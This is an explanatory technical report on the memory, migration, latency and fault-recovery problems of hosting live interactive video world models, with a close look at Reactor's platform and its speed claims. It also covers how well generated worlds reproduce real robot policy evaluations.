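Chatbots keep a lot in memory. In an example from *Vesta* (2026), which describes a scheduler for chatbots, the key-value cache for one request takes up 10 GB. The request has about 64,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that a transformer works on. Hosts keep these caches because people continue their conversations, and 80.6 percent of the requests in *Vesta* could reuse at least 90 percent of the cache for their prompt. But losing a cache only causes a delay, because the host can rebuild it from the text, which is a complete record of the conversation.

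For a clip, only the total time matters. *Xema* (2026) tests a system for hosting image and video generators, with a default deadline of 2.5 times the shortest time in which the system could complete the request. A clip that needs at least one minute could therefore take two and a half minutes and still meet the deadline.

A live session has far more deadlines than a chatbot request. MIRA starts a new compressed frame every 100 milliseconds, so an hour of play has 36,000 deadlines. Nvidia's *FlashDreams*, a software library for running interactive world models, therefore uses different optimisations from those for one-shot clips.

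A film streaming service sends video ahead of time to protect viewers from delays. Li and Chen (2026) point out in *Stateful Worlds, Stateless Elasticity* that an interactive world can't do this, because the next frames depend on an action the user hasn't taken yet.

### How much memory does one session need?

*Quant VideoGen* (2026) gives a formula for the size of a video model's key-value cache:

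cache size = 2 × layers × tokens × width × bytes per number

The 2 is there because the model stores both a key and a value. Layers are the transformer's successive processing stages, and width is how many numbers each key or value contains. For video, a token is a small patch of a compressed frame.

The 14-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1 has 40 layers and a width of 5,120. According to *Wan* (2025), its encoder shrinks the height and width of a frame by a factor of 8, and the transformer then groups the result into squares of two by two. Each token therefore covers 16 by 16 pixels, and a frame of 832 by 480 pixels contains

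(832 ÷ 16) × (480 ÷ 16) = 52 × 30 = 1,560 tokens

A five-second clip has 21 compressed frames, or 32,760 tokens. *VideoMLA* (2026) gives the same two token counts for the smaller version of Wan 2.1. At two bytes per number, the cache comes to

2 × 40 × 32,760 × 5,120 × 2 bytes = 26.8 GB

*Krea Realtime 14B* (Millon, 2025) describes turning the 14-billion-parameter Wan into a live model and reports that the cache could grow to 25 GB per chip during training. This supports the figure of 26.8 billion bytes, which equals 25.0 GB when a gigabyte is counted as 2³⁰ bytes, as engineers often do for memory.

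The model's 14 billion parameters take up 28 GB at 2 bytes each. All users on a chip can share the parameters, but each user needs a separate cache. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, which is enough for the model and one full cache (55 GB in total) but not for a second cache, which would bring the total to 82 GB.

Developers can make the cache smaller. Krea's live model keeps only three compressed frames of history, which takes 3.8 GB by the same formula. Millon chose this mainly for speed and to limit drift, but the model can't produce movements that depend on a longer history. *Quant VideoGen* instead stores the numbers with fewer digits, which shrinks the cache by up to seven times and adds less than 4 percent to the generation time. FlashDreams can spread a long history over several chips, but then one user occupies all of them.

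Processing speed also limits how many users a chip can serve. Krea's model generates only 11 frames a second on a B200, so the chip is too slow to serve a second user at the same time, even if its memory has room for that user's cache.

### How long does it take to move?

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TurboServe*, report the link speeds in two clusters belonging to Shengshu Technology, the Chinese company behind the Vidu video models. Chips in the same server exchange data at 956 GB a second, and servers exchange it at 50 GB a second. Many rented machines have slower networks. For the 26.8 GB cache, dividing size by speed gives:

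| Link | GB per second | Time to move 26.8 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Between chips in one server | 956 | 0.03 s |
| Between servers in Shengshu's clusters | 50 | 0.54 s |
| Between servers on a 100-gigabit network | 12.5 | 2.1 s |
| Between servers on a 25-gigabit network | 3.1 | 8.6 s |

These times are minimums that assume the whole link is free. A game that shows a frame every 50 milliseconds, as MIRA does, would miss about 11 frames during the half-second move and 43 during the two-second one. The simplest policy is therefore to leave a session on the chip where it began.

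When several sessions share a chip, the load can become uneven as users come and go. Suppose two chips start with four sessions each. If three users leave the first and one joins the second, the first is nearly idle while the second is overloaded.

### Moving sessions and releasing chips

TurboServe is Shengshu's solution to this problem. Its basic software collects the sessions on a chip that are ready for their next chunk and processes them together. When a user goes idle, the software frees space on the chip by moving the session state to the server's ordinary memory, then copies it back when the user returns.

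The scheduler runs whenever a session starts, ends, pauses or resumes:

1. It places each newly active session on the chip where it will do least harm to the slowest session.
2. It finds the chip with the slowest chunks and works out what would happen if each of its sessions moved to each of the other chips.
3. It makes the move with the largest gain, which is the reduction in the slowest chunk time minus a charge for the move itself. It repeats this until no move is worthwhile.
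4. It calculates how many chips it needs, then adds or releases some if the load is too far from its target.

The calculation in the last step is

chips needed = active sessions ÷ (sessions per chip × target load)

rounded up. With 40 active sessions, room for five on each chip and a target load of 80 percent, the host needs 10 chips. Before releasing a chip, the scheduler moves its sessions elsewhere. A session moves only between chunks, so no chunk is interrupted halfway.

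Jiang and colleagues replayed records of real use on 16 of Nvidia's H20 chips and 64 of its newer B300s. They compared TurboServe with three simpler methods, which assigned sessions to chips in rotation, by current load, or by free memory. None of these moved running sessions or changed the number of chips. At equal cost, TurboServe cut the longest time to generate a chunk by an average of 37.5 percent. At equal speed, it cut the cost of the chips by 37.2 percent.

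Most of the saving came from releasing chips. When the researchers turned off chip release, costs rose by an average of 42.9 percent, compared with 15.0 percent when they stopped sessions from moving. Shengshu can use released chips for its other work, but a host that has reserved its chips for a long period, as Reactor has, pays for them even when they are idle.

Moves took 23 to 30 milliseconds on average, 2 to 3 percent of the time needed to generate a chunk. That is faster than you might expect from the table above, partly because the models are smaller. Li and Chen measured a 3.5 GB cache for LongLive-1.3B, the smallest model in Jiang and colleagues' tests. Moving even that much data between servers at 50 GB a second would take 71 milliseconds, so most moves probably stayed within one server or involved less data.

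In the tests that measured moves, chunks took an average of 0.9 to 1.2 seconds to generate. That may be fast enough for someone typing prompts, but it is far too slow for steering a car.

### Lowering quality to keep up

Instead of moving a session, a host can make its next chunk cheaper. Xia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Resource Management and Quality Control for Streaming Video Generation*, built a system called SlackServe that does this when a video is about to stall. For each user, it calculates

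credit = video waiting to be shown − time to finish the current chunk − time to generate the next one

SlackServe first serves the users with the least credit, which is the amount of video a user has waiting minus the time needed to finish the current chunk and generate the next. For example, if a user has two seconds of video waiting, the current chunk needs another 0.3 seconds, and the next will take 0.7, the credit is one second. If there still isn't enough time, SlackServe generates the chunk with fewer denoising steps, a shorter history or less precise numbers, but it normally won't go below a set quality. It can also move a session or temporarily give it a second chip.

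On 16 H100s, SlackServe's share of chunks delivered on time was 1.64 to 3.29 times that of the systems it was compared with. One of those systems, StreamDiffusionV2, aims for a high total frame rate. In one case its average frame rate matched the playback speed, but some users' videos stalled while others ran ahead. In a separate test, SlackServe delivered 59 percent of chunks on time by putting urgent users first, 81 percent when it also adjusted quality, and 93 percent when it also moved sessions and lent chips. VBench scores fell by less than 0.6 percent across the main comparisons.

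These videos lasted only 5 to 15 seconds, and the system could usually build up a reserve of chunks. That reserve becomes useless when a user changes the prompt. SlackServe still delivered at least 90 percent of chunks on time in a test with prompt changes, but a player who presses a key several times a second leaves it almost no reserve.

Variable quality is also a problem for testing robots. If a busy host uses fewer denoising steps, a robot might drop a generated cup that it would have held an hour earlier. A robotics developer would therefore want the quality settings fixed, or at least recorded with each result.

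### Moving a session without changing it

Li and Chen set a stricter standard, requiring that a session continue after a move exactly as it would have on the old chip. They mainly used Matrix-Game 2.0, an interactive world model that generates frames in chunks of 12. On an RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card, each chunk takes 376 milliseconds to generate, and a new one is due every 400 milliseconds. The card has enough memory for four or five sessions' caches, but only enough time to generate one session at full quality. Processing four sessions together raised total output by just 16 percent.

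A host can shorten the pause by copying the cache while the model keeps working, then stopping the model briefly to copy whatever has changed. This works well for chatbots because a conversation's cache grows without changing the older part. Llumnix, a system for hosting chatbots, pauses for only 20 to 30 milliseconds however long the conversation is.

In Matrix-Game 2.0, generation rewrites about three-quarters of the cache at each step. When Li and Chen tried to copy the cache from a running session, 78 percent of it had changed by the end of each round of copying, so the copy was always out of date. They had to stop the model to finish the copy, and this final pause lasted 1.14 seconds.

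WorldMove, a system for moving a live session from one chip to another, normally waits for the end of a chunk and stops the session before copying. It packs the necessary 1.67 GB of data together, sends it to the new chip and compares checksums, which are short numbers calculated from the data to detect copying errors. The session moves to the new chip only if the checksums match, and otherwise stays on the original.

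To decide whether a move is possible, Li and Chen require

link speed ≥ *S* ÷ *H* + *D*

where *S* is the amount of data to move, *H* is the time allowed, and *D* is how fast the model changes the data during the copy. If the session has stopped, *D* is zero. For Matrix-Game 2.0, with 0.4 seconds allowed, the host needs

1.67 GB ÷ 0.4 s = 4.2 GB a second

or about 33 gigabits a second. If the session keeps running, *D* is 0.93 GB a second and the requirement rises to 41 gigabits. A 25-gigabit network is too slow either way. The total time, including checks and installation, must also stay within the limit.

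Moving the state between two H100s in the same server took 18.8 milliseconds, compared with 1,899 milliseconds for saving it and loading it again. Moving it between machines on a 100-gigabit network took 141 to 146 milliseconds, but that test used 1.67 GB of synthetic data instead of a real session. Li and Chen tested live sessions separately, and these continued identically after being moved.

A move that fits within the 400-millisecond limit can still delay the picture. If the RTX 5090 finished one chunk, paused for 141 milliseconds and then generated the next, the second chunk would be ready after

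376 + 141 + 376 = 893 ms

instead of the required 800. Li and Chen did move a live session between two A800 chips without making any chunks late, but there each chunk had 600 milliseconds.

One rented machine corrupted data during a transfer without reporting an error, but WorldMove detected the damage using checksums and rejected the copy. According to Li and Chen, TurboServe checks only that the data has arrived, so it could have installed the damaged session.

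Moving many sessions at once is harder. In one test on the 100-gigabit network, a single move took 182 milliseconds, but two moves to the same machine took about 655 milliseconds each, and three took 1.7 seconds. The fix was to let each machine receive only one session at a time and reject moves that wouldn't finish in time. At one level of demand, this cut late moves from 57 out of 72 to 5, but it also rejected 32. A host that needs to empty a server quickly therefore needs several other servers with room.

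Whether a session has to stay identical when it is moved depends on its use. Li and Chen found that shrinking the cache with approximate methods made the later video diverge sharply from the original. *Quant VideoGen* found that heavily compressed caches still gave video with almost the same quality scores. These results are compatible, because a video can look just as good while showing something different. A player might accept a slightly different street, but an engineer comparing two robot policies can't allow the move to change what happens.

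### What happens when a machine fails?

WorldMove can move sessions off a machine before planned repairs, but it can't recover a session from a chip that has already failed, because it has to read that chip's memory.

The host could keep a record of the starting image, the random numbers and every command, and generate the session again. This takes almost as long as the original session. At 376 milliseconds for each 400-millisecond chunk, replaying ten minutes on the RTX 5090 would take 9.4 minutes. The new chip also has to be of the same type. Li and Chen got identical results from different chips of one type, but when they changed the type, the stored numbers differed from the first chunk. (After that first chunk, the pictures remained almost indistinguishable, so this matters more for exact tests than for games.)

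Regular backups would be quicker to restore. On one workstation, Li and Chen copied a session to ordinary memory in about 30 milliseconds, and copying it back took about as long. A host could send such a copy to another machine every few seconds, so that after a failure the user would lose only what had happened since the last copy. But each backup uses network capacity, and on a busy chip even a 30-millisecond pause can make a chunk late.

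*DHSched* (2026) describes a system for live avatars, which are generated characters that talk with users. The system stores any unprocessed input and the information needed to rebuild a session outside the machine that generates the video, so the session can recover if that machine becomes unavailable. This suits avatars because their essential information is already stored elsewhere. A generated world may be harder to recover because some details, such as the position of a cup behind a box, may exist only in the cache lost with the machine.

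### Spare capacity or full chips?

A MIRA match uses its chip for 70 of every 100 milliseconds, and the remaining 30 are too few for a second match. Even when several sessions fit on a chip, the host has to leave some places empty in case idle users return or several new users arrive at once.

In the earlier example, 40 active sessions needed 10 chips at a target load of 80 percent. If the host lowers the target to 25 percent, it needs

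40 ÷ (5 × 0.25) = 32 chips

and pays more than three times as much for the same sessions. Jiang and colleagues found that these two targets were the best choices for their steadiest and most erratic patterns of demand. The erratic pattern cost about 2.3 times as much to serve, but this isn't a clean measure of the price of unpredictability, because its peak was also higher, at 59 active sessions instead of 23.

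In another test, on eight H100s, moving sessions while keeping all the chips cut the longest chunk time by 27 percent but saved no money. Moving sessions and also releasing chips cut costs by 40 percent but shortened the longest chunk time by only 8 percent.

Li and Chen estimated how many chips a host could free by suspending idle users. Based on records of 776 desktop gaming sessions, they calculated that suspending users after five seconds without input would free 13.2 percent of the chips. That fell to 0.8 percent if users were active 95 percent of the time. Both figures are simulated and leave out the spare chips needed for users who return. Those chips must already have the model loaded, because in real tests installing a session took about a tenth of a second on a prepared chip and 11 seconds on an unprepared one. Longer sessions with more pauses would free more chips, but Matrix-Game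 2.0's picture becomes unusable after about ten seconds of continuous generation.

Larger chunks can also make better use of a chip, though they usually slow the response. The method in *Speculative Sampling in Interactive Video Generation* (2026) cut the typical response time with large chunks from 3.11 seconds to 1.35 on a version of Wan. Across three models, the chip was busy only 20 to 25 percent of the time with large chunks, which suggests that it could serve more users. But the users in the paper changed their instructions only 3 to 11 times a minute, and a response time of over a second is still too long for a game.

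A more promising option for robotics is to fill the gaps in a live session with work that has no deadline. Li and Chen gave each of eight A800 chips one live session and one background job. When the chip alternated between them, 6.27 percent of the live chunks were late. When the live session had priority, only 0.44 percent were late and the background jobs still finished. Reserving the chip for the live session reduced this to 0.36 percent, but the background job got nothing done. In the last two cases, the live sessions could drop from three denoising steps to two, so lower quality may explain some of the improvement. Many robot tests could run in the background, because when both the robot and its world are simulated, the policy can wait for the next image.

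## What does Reactor's product do, and how fast is it?

Reactor has separate software for the two groups of developers it serves. Model developers use Reactor Runtime, a Python framework that turns a trained model into a live service. Application builders use a software development kit (SDK), a library of ready-made functions that connects their website or program to that service. Both are still in beta, and Reactor warns that new releases can break programs written for older ones.

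### Putting a model on the platform

Researchers usually write a video model as a script that runs once and saves a file at the end. To run the model on Reactor, they turn the script into a loop. In the simplest example from Reactor, the program works like this:

1. It loads the model onto the chip.
2. It reads the current inputs, such as the user's prompt.
3. It generates the next frame and hands it to Reactor Runtime.
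4. It goes back to step 2.

Reactor Runtime compresses the frames and sends them to the user over WebRTC, the technology that web browsers use for video calls. The user's commands come back over the same connection. If the user changes the prompt while the model is working on a frame, the model picks up the new prompt the next time it reaches step 2.

The developer can test all this on their own machine before uploading the model. Reactor advertises that a model goes live within three minutes of being published, and promises never to access or train on the developer's data. That promise matters to a robotics company that wants to run a private model on somebody else's chips.

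Developers also choose which commands their model accepts. Helios, a video model on the platform, accepts prompts and reference images. Reactor's published software isn't limited to entertainment, so a developer could also define a command that carries a robot arm's joint angles.

Reactor's guide describes a cycle in which the model waits for a user, then generates video. When the user leaves, the program clears that user's session state but keeps the model loaded for the next one. If Reactor's public service follows this cycle, every active user occupies a whole copy of the model. TurboServe, by contrast, processes several sessions together on one chip.

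### One session from start to finish

Suppose an application builder makes a website where visitors can change a generated forest by typing prompts. The website uses Helios, which has 14 billion parameters. Reactor divides the visitor's connection into four states:

- **Disconnected.** The visitor has opened the page, but there is no session yet.
- **Connecting.** The visitor's browser asks Reactor to create a session.
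- **Waiting.** The session exists, and Reactor is finding a chip for it. This typically takes a few seconds.
- **Ready.** The browser has a direct connection to the chip, so it can send commands and receive video.

According to an older Reactor guide, the service immediately disconnected visitors by default when every chip was busy. Builders could instead put visitors in a queue and show them their place in it.

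Helios starts generating video only after the browser sends a prompt and a start command. After that, the visitor can change the prompt, swap the reference image or pause. The builder can also schedule prompts in advance. In one of Reactor's examples, the video begins in a forest at dawn and a deer appears at chunk 10.

If the visitor's connection drops, the session can stay on the chip for 30 seconds. A visitor who reconnects in time finds the forest as they left it. After 30 seconds, Reactor ends the session and the forest is lost. This protects against a brief network failure, but not a chip failure.

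The visitor could also be a program. According to Reactor, the Python version of the SDK delivers each frame as an array of numbers. Robot policies normally receive camera images in this form, so a policy could take the generated video as input and send back commands without a person involved.

Reactor sends less data when the connection is poor. A person would notice a slightly blurrier picture and carry on, but a policy might behave differently on a slow network than on a fast one, even with the same model and starting image.

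### Which models does Reactor offer?

When the platform opened, Reactor listed only Helios and LingBot. Ahmed Ahres (2026), Reactor's head of go-to-market, presented four models in *The Next Medium*, a conference talk in mid-2026. By July 27, API Evangelist, a site that catalogues programming interfaces, listed seven. TanStack has the longest list, with eight models. It is undated but probably from September or later, because it includes Visko's Orbis. Demaitre (2026) reported in *Visko launches Orbis live model and closes pre-seed funding round* that Orbis opened to the public on September 1.

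| Model | Maker | What the user can do | Earliest of these lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helios | ByteDance | Change the prompt or reference image during the video | Initial release |
| LingBot | Robbyant | Move through a generated world with the keyboard | Initial release |
| LongLive 2 | Nvidia | Direct a film shot by shot | Mid-2026 talk |
| SANA-Streaming | Nvidia | Edit video from a camera or a file | Mid-2026 talk |
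| LingBot World 2 | Robbyant | Move through a generated world | July 27 |
| Happy Oyster | Not stated | Move through a world as the model generates it | July 27 |
| Orbis | Visko | Change the prompt during the video | Undated |
| LTX2 | Not stated | Generate live video, including talking characters | Undated |

The table leaves out X2, which only API Evangelist lists, and Fast-H3, which only TanStack lists. A team called Robbyant introduced LingBot in the paper *Advancing Open-source World Models* (2026), but Ahres credited LingBot to Alibaba.

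Two of the models are Nvidia's, and both were on the platform months before the October announcement. This shows that Reactor runs models Nvidia has released, but not that the two companies have a commercial agreement.

Models can also disappear. Reactor once offered WorldCore, which users steered with keyboard and camera commands, but it is missing from all the later model lists. A game studio could switch to another model, but a robotics team would have trouble comparing this year's test results with last year's if the simulated world had changed.

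### Can any of them simulate a robot?

None of the listed models is described as accepting robot actions. The closest is LingBot, which Reactor says lets users move forwards, backwards, left or right, and turn the view horizontally or vertically. These controls might crudely imitate a robot on wheels, but there is no arm to control, and users can't specify how far to move.

Reactor told Shao in October that it could run models that respond to robot actions. This may well be true, since a customer could upload such a model privately without it appearing on a public list.

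Suitable models exist. Nvidia's Cosmos 3 Sim-Bimanual, which simulates two-armed robots, generates 48.1 frames a second on a single GB300, a recent data-centre chip, according to a Korean-language summary by the developer forum PyTorchKR (2026). Its licence allows commercial use, so Reactor could offer it to everyone. The summary dates from November, so the model may be too new for the lists. Nvidia also has Cosmos-H-Dreams, a live simulator for surgical robots that runs on one workstation chip, using Nvidia's FlashDreams software. If Reactor added a model like these to its public catalogue, outsiders could try the robotics product themselves.

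### What do the speed claims measure?

Reactor and its investors have published several latency figures, and the largest is 25 times the smallest.

| Claim | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 second, "round-trip latency" | Reactor's documentation, undated | Not defined |
| Under 50 ms, "frame latency" | Lightspeed, May 2026 | Probably the delivery of a finished frame |
| Under 100 ms, anywhere in the world | Ahres, mid-2026 | A requirement for real-time use, not a measurement |
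| Under 40 ms "end to end", at 60 or more frames a second | Reactor's October release, via Nexithon Technologies | Start and end points not given |

This doesn't mean that Reactor became 25 times faster. There are at least three different quantities that these figures could describe:

- Network delay is the time that data takes to travel between the user and the server. It depends mainly on distance and the quality of the connection.
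- Time per frame is one second divided by the frame rate. At 16 frames a second it is 62.5 milliseconds, and at 60 it is 16.7.
- Response time runs from the moment the user sends a command to the moment they see the first frame that reflects it.

Response time includes several steps:

response time = trip to the server + wait for the next chunk + time to generate it + trip back

Compressing and displaying the video add a little more.

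The 50-millisecond figure almost certainly leaves out most of this. In its guide for model developers, Reactor uses "sub-50ms delivery latency" to describe streaming frames to users, which starts only when the model has finished a frame. Lightspeed didn't define "frame latency", but it was probably repeating the same number. Fast delivery is useful, but the model can still be slow to react.

The one-second figure may not come from Reactor's own measurements either. Reactor lists LingBot at 16 frames a second with a latency under one second, the same figures Robbyant gave in its January paper. Reactor's page also gives two video resolutions, 832 by 480 pixels and 1664 by 960. The second is exactly twice the first in each direction, so Reactor may be enlarging the model's output. The page doesn't specify which resolution the latency applies to.

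An audience member at Ahres's talk asked how to get from 16 frames a second to 30. Ahres answered that Reactor could spread the model over several chips, optimise its weights and store its numbers with fewer digits, and said that reaching 30 was a matter of priorities. These changes would also shorten the response time if they made each chunk faster to generate, whereas raising the frame rate by using larger chunks would lengthen it.

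### Is 40 milliseconds plausible?

Nexithon Technologies interprets the October figure as the delay between an action and the model's response. For that to be true, the model would have to generate very few frames at a time.

Take a model that generates one frame at a time and needs the full 16.7 milliseconds for each. As with MIRA, the worst case is a command that just misses the start of a frame:

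16.7 ms + 16.7 ms = 33.4 ms

This leaves 6.6 milliseconds for the network, the compression and the screen, which might be barely enough if the user is in the same city as the chip. A command that happens to arrive at a better moment would leave more time.

If a model generates four frames per step, each step covers 67 milliseconds of video at 60 frames a second, so a command that arrives just after a step begins could wait more than 40 milliseconds before the model starts to act on it. Among Reactor's own models, Helios generates 33 frames at a time and SANA-Streaming generates 24.

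The claimed figure of 40 milliseconds could still be correct for a model that works frame by frame, or for a narrower measurement such as the delay added by Reactor's software. It can't be the response time of the platform's models in general.

### How long does Helios take to respond?

Reactor lets users send commands to Helios at any time, but each command takes effect only when the next chunk begins. Gaga AI's *Helios AI*, a blog post from a company that sells video tools, equates 1,452 frames of Helios video with about 60 seconds at 24 frames a second. At that rate, one chunk lasts

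33 ÷ 24 = 1.375 seconds

so a new prompt may have to wait about 1.4 seconds before the model starts to use it. The average wait, for prompts sent at random moments, is about 0.7 seconds.

The model then has to generate the new chunk. To keep the video playing smoothly, it has to do this in no more than 1.375 seconds. If it needs all of that time, the longest possible delay on the server is

1.375 + 1.375 = 2.75 seconds

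A faster chip would reduce the second part but not the first. Gaga AI says Helios runs at 19.5 frames a second on a single H100, or 1.7 seconds per chunk. That is slightly too slow for playback at 24 frames a second, so if Reactor streams Helios at that rate, it must be using faster hardware or better-optimised software.

Now suppose the user is 2,000 kilometres from the chip. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so the minimum for a command to get there and a picture to come back is

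2 × 2,000 ÷ 200,000 = 0.02 seconds

or 20 milliseconds. Real connections take longer, because cables don't run in straight lines and network equipment adds delays of its own.

Removing these 20 milliseconds by moving the chip next to the user would cut Helios's longest delay by less than 1 percent, while halving the chunk size could cut it by about half. For a service that aims to respond in 40 milliseconds, the same 20 milliseconds would be half the time available.

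Ahres wants a user in India, for example, to reach a chip in India or as near as possible. But Nexithon Technologies didn't list India among the places where Reactor had live or planned deployments. A user in Mumbai who connected to a chip in Tokyo, about 6,700 kilometres away, would have a network delay of at least 67 milliseconds. That is two-thirds of Ahres's 100 milliseconds, not counting the time the model takes to run.

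### Commands that never arrive

In LingBot, pressing a key sets a direction, and the model reads that direction when it starts a chunk. This can delay a command, and Reactor warns that if a user taps and releases a key before the next chunk starts, the tap may have no visible effect.

Robot policies often send many commands a second. If a policy controlled a model like this one, each new command would overwrite the last, and the model would use only the one in place at the start of each chunk. A world model for robots has to accept a series of actions for each chunk, as the simulator by Zheng, Li and colleagues does with its blocks of 16 frames. Reactor's software lets model developers define a command that carries such a series, but they have to build it themselves.

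Reactor's version of SANA-Streaming has a similar delay. It returns a chunk of edited video every 1 to 1.5 seconds, and a new editing instruction takes effect at the next chunk. This delay is fine for changing the background behind a speaker, but a robot that steered by the edited video would be acting on out-of-date images.

### Has anyone checked?

As of early December 2026, nobody outside Reactor appears to have published measurements of its response time. Nexithon Technologies expects Reactor to publish results on named Nvidia hardware by December 31, but Reactor doesn't seem to have done so yet.

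Sapphire's comparison with the rest of the industry is no more well supported. The investor puts the industry's average latency at more than 400 milliseconds, according to Nexithon Technologies, which notes that the figure doesn't come from an independent benchmark. Readers can't compare it with Reactor's 40 milliseconds without knowing which services Sapphire averaged and what start and end points it used to measure latency.

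Reactor's SDK reports the network's round-trip time, frames received per second, and connection problems such as lost data, but Reactor lists no statistic for response time, the time from a command to a visible change.

An application builder could measure the delay, though. With LingBot, a program could record the time, send a command to look left, and examine each incoming frame until the view begins to turn. Repeating this a few hundred times, at random points within a chunk, would give the typical delay and the worst cases. Running the same test from several cities would show how much the network contributes to the delay.

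Comparing Reactor with other software that can run LingBot would also show how much of the model's speed is due to Reactor. Nvidia's *lingbot world* has instructions for serving the model live over WebRTC, with an example that uses four chips. SGLang, an open-source program for running AI models, lets the operator choose the number of frames per chunk. A fair comparison would use the same chips, resolution and chunk size. If Reactor publishes its best frame rate in December without the response time and these settings, customers will still not know how quickly its models react.

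### What Reactor leaves to its customers

Ahres said in the talk that application builders have used Reactor for livestreams in which viewers vote on what happens next, for cooking simulations, and for medical simulations that show what happens when somebody gives or withdraws a medicine. The cooking and medical uses surprised Ahres.

In the medical example, Reactor generates a plausible video of a patient, but nothing in its service makes the patient respond to the medicine as a real one would. When an audience member asked about checking simulations against fixed rules, Ahres replied, "we don't do any of that today". Developers have built such checks on top of the platform, and Reactor reuses some that are open source.

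For a robot test, a customer might need a program that detects when a cup has passed through a table or vanished from a gripper. The program must first recognise the cup in the picture, and it can also make mistakes.

Reactor can't yet tell customers how consistent its models are, either. Ahres called measuring consistency an unsolved problem for the whole field and said that people currently judge it by watching the video. That is a little too pessimistic, because Robbyant tested LingBot with VBench, the video-quality benchmark, according to Ahres's edited talk. But VBench doesn't measure whether a robot would really have dropped the cup, and Reactor's research team hasn't explained how it plans to do better.

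Repeating a test exactly may also take extra work. Both Helios and LingBot let users fix the random numbers a session starts from. Helios can also tie a prompt to a particular chunk, so the prompt arrives at the same point in every run. LingBot's movement commands have no such option, so a network delay could push a command into the next chunk and make two otherwise identical runs diverge.

The simplest solution would be for the world to stop after each chunk until the policy chooses its next action. LingBot can pause, but Reactor then allows only two commands, resume and reset, so the policy can't change direction before the world starts moving again. A developer who brings their own model could write a loop that waits for each action. The world would then advance in turns rather than in real time, which is fine for testing a robot.

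## Can robots be tested and trained inside a generated world?

Taiuti argues that generating test scenes with world models would save robotics developers much of the time and money they spend building scenes for physics simulators, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia.

Experiments from 2026 support part of this argument. World models can already rank policies well, which helps a developer choose between them. They are less reliable at predicting how often a policy will succeed, and even less reliable at predicting whether a single attempt will succeed. There is also some evidence that robots can learn in generated worlds, but much less of it.

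### A test without a robot

Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RoboWorld*, tried to reproduce the results of RoboArena, a benchmark that ranks policies on real robots. They took eight policies from the benchmark and the camera images from the start of its real trials. Their world model generated everything after that. One test goes like this:

1. The policy receives the starting images from fixed cameras and a camera on the robot's wrist, the positions of the robot's joints, and a written instruction.
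2. The policy outputs a short series of commands for the joints and the gripper.
3. Ordinary software calculates where those commands would move the gripper.
4. The world model takes the gripper's new positions and generates the next four frames for each camera.
5. The policy receives the newest images and chooses its next actions. This continues for 30 seconds of video.
6. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, receives one frame per second and gives the attempt a score from 0 to 5.

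This is a closed-loop test, which means the policy reacts to the results of its own actions. If the generated cup slides away, the policy can reach for it again. The world model never receives the written instruction, so it has no direct information about which result counts as success.

Jeon and colleagues generated 4,186 attempts in about 100 hours of computing on H100 chips. This comes to

100 × 3,600 ÷ 4,186 = 86 seconds

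of chip time for each 30-second attempt, not counting the judge. One chip is therefore slower than one real robot. But a developer can rent a hundred chips for an hour, and nobody has to put the objects back after each attempt.

Because the policy can wait for each image, the developer cares less about response time than about how many attempts a chip can process in an hour and whether the results are right.

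### What does a correlation of 0.989 show?

The policies' average scores in RoboWorld had a correlation of 0.989 with their RoboArena scores, close to the maximum of 1. But a correlation measures only how closely the points on a graph follow a straight line. Suppose three policies succeed in 20, 40 and 60 percent of real attempts, and a world model gives them 40, 60 and 80 percent. The correlation is exactly 1, although every figure is 20 points too high.

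Researchers use several measures to compare the two sets of results:

- Pearson correlation is the straight-line measure just described. The figure of 0.989 is of this kind.
- Spearman correlation looks only at the order of the policies. With eight policies, swapping two neighbours lowers it from 1 to 0.976. RoboWorld scored 0.970.
- Ranking error takes each policy and finds the largest real difference between it and any policy that the test put on the wrong side of it. It then averages these differences, so confusing two nearly equal policies costs little.
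- Absolute error is the average gap between the success rate in the world model and the real one, ignoring its direction.

The first three help a developer choose between policies, but someone deciding whether a robot is reliable enough to sell needs a low absolute error.

Some simple algebra shows how a test can get the order right and the success rates wrong. Let *p* be a policy's real success rate. Let *h* be the share of real successes that the test counts as successes, and *f* the share of real failures that it also counts as successes. Then

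measured success rate = *h* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*) = *f* + (*h* − *f*) × *p*

This is a straight line. If *h* and *f* are the same for every policy, and *h* is larger than *f*, then with enough attempts the policies will be ranked correctly and the correlation will be 1.

Zheng and colleagues, for example, used their robot simulator, WorldLine, to generate videos of individual attempts and had another AI model judge whether each one succeeded. Its judgments were right 74 percent of the time. If the test were equally accurate for successes and failures, *h* would be 0.74 and *f* would be 0.26. A policy with a real success rate of 20 percent would then score 36 percent, and one with a real rate of 80 percent would score 64. The better policy would still score higher, but the gap would shrink from 60 points to 29.

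(Three competing world models scored between 71 and 73 percent with the same judge, although their videos of failed attempts matched the real robot's movements much less closely. The judge may therefore be limiting the result more than the videos are.)

The order can be wrong when *h* and *f* differ between policies. For example, if a world model tends to show failures as successes, a policy that narrowly misses its grasps could gain more from those errors than a policy that reaches for the wrong object.

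### Comparisons with real robots and with simulators

Wang and colleagues tested their simulator against a real robot on four tasks: pushing a T-shaped block, routing a rope, grasping a mug and sweeping up a pile of small pieces. They trained four types of policy and kept partly trained versions of them. Each policy started from the same 20 arrangements of objects in the real world and in the generated one. The two sets of scores correlated strongly on all four tasks. On every task except pushing the block, policies tended to score slightly higher in the generated world. The arrangements came from the range covered by the world model's training data, which made them easier to simulate.

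Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) also made a comparison with real robots in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*. They found a correlation of 0.983 across six policies from RoboArena, with 90 trials each. The ranking error was 0.002, so any policies in the wrong order differed by less than one percentage point in reality.

However, this test was not closed-loop. The world model received the first image and the complete series of actions from each trial, then predicted the result. This shows that the model can predict the results of known actions, but not that it can replace the robot while a policy is choosing those actions. The actions might even reveal the result, since a robot that has missed a cup may reach for it again.

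Two other studies used a physics simulator as the reference. *PrimeSim* (Davies, Ma and colleagues, 2026) ran eight versions of one policy from the same 300 starting situations in its world model and in the LIBERO simulator. *DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) predicted the result of each of 240 action sequences from four policies in RoboTwin, a simulator for two-armed robots.

| Study | Reference | Closed loop? | Judge | Result |
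|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeon and colleagues | Real robots, 8 policies | Yes | GPT-4o | Correlation 0.989 |
| Wang and colleagues | Real robot, 4 types of policy | Yes | Task scores, such as rope clips threaded | Strong correlation on all 4 tasks |
| Tu and colleagues | Real robots, 6 policies | No | GPT-5 | Correlation 0.983 |
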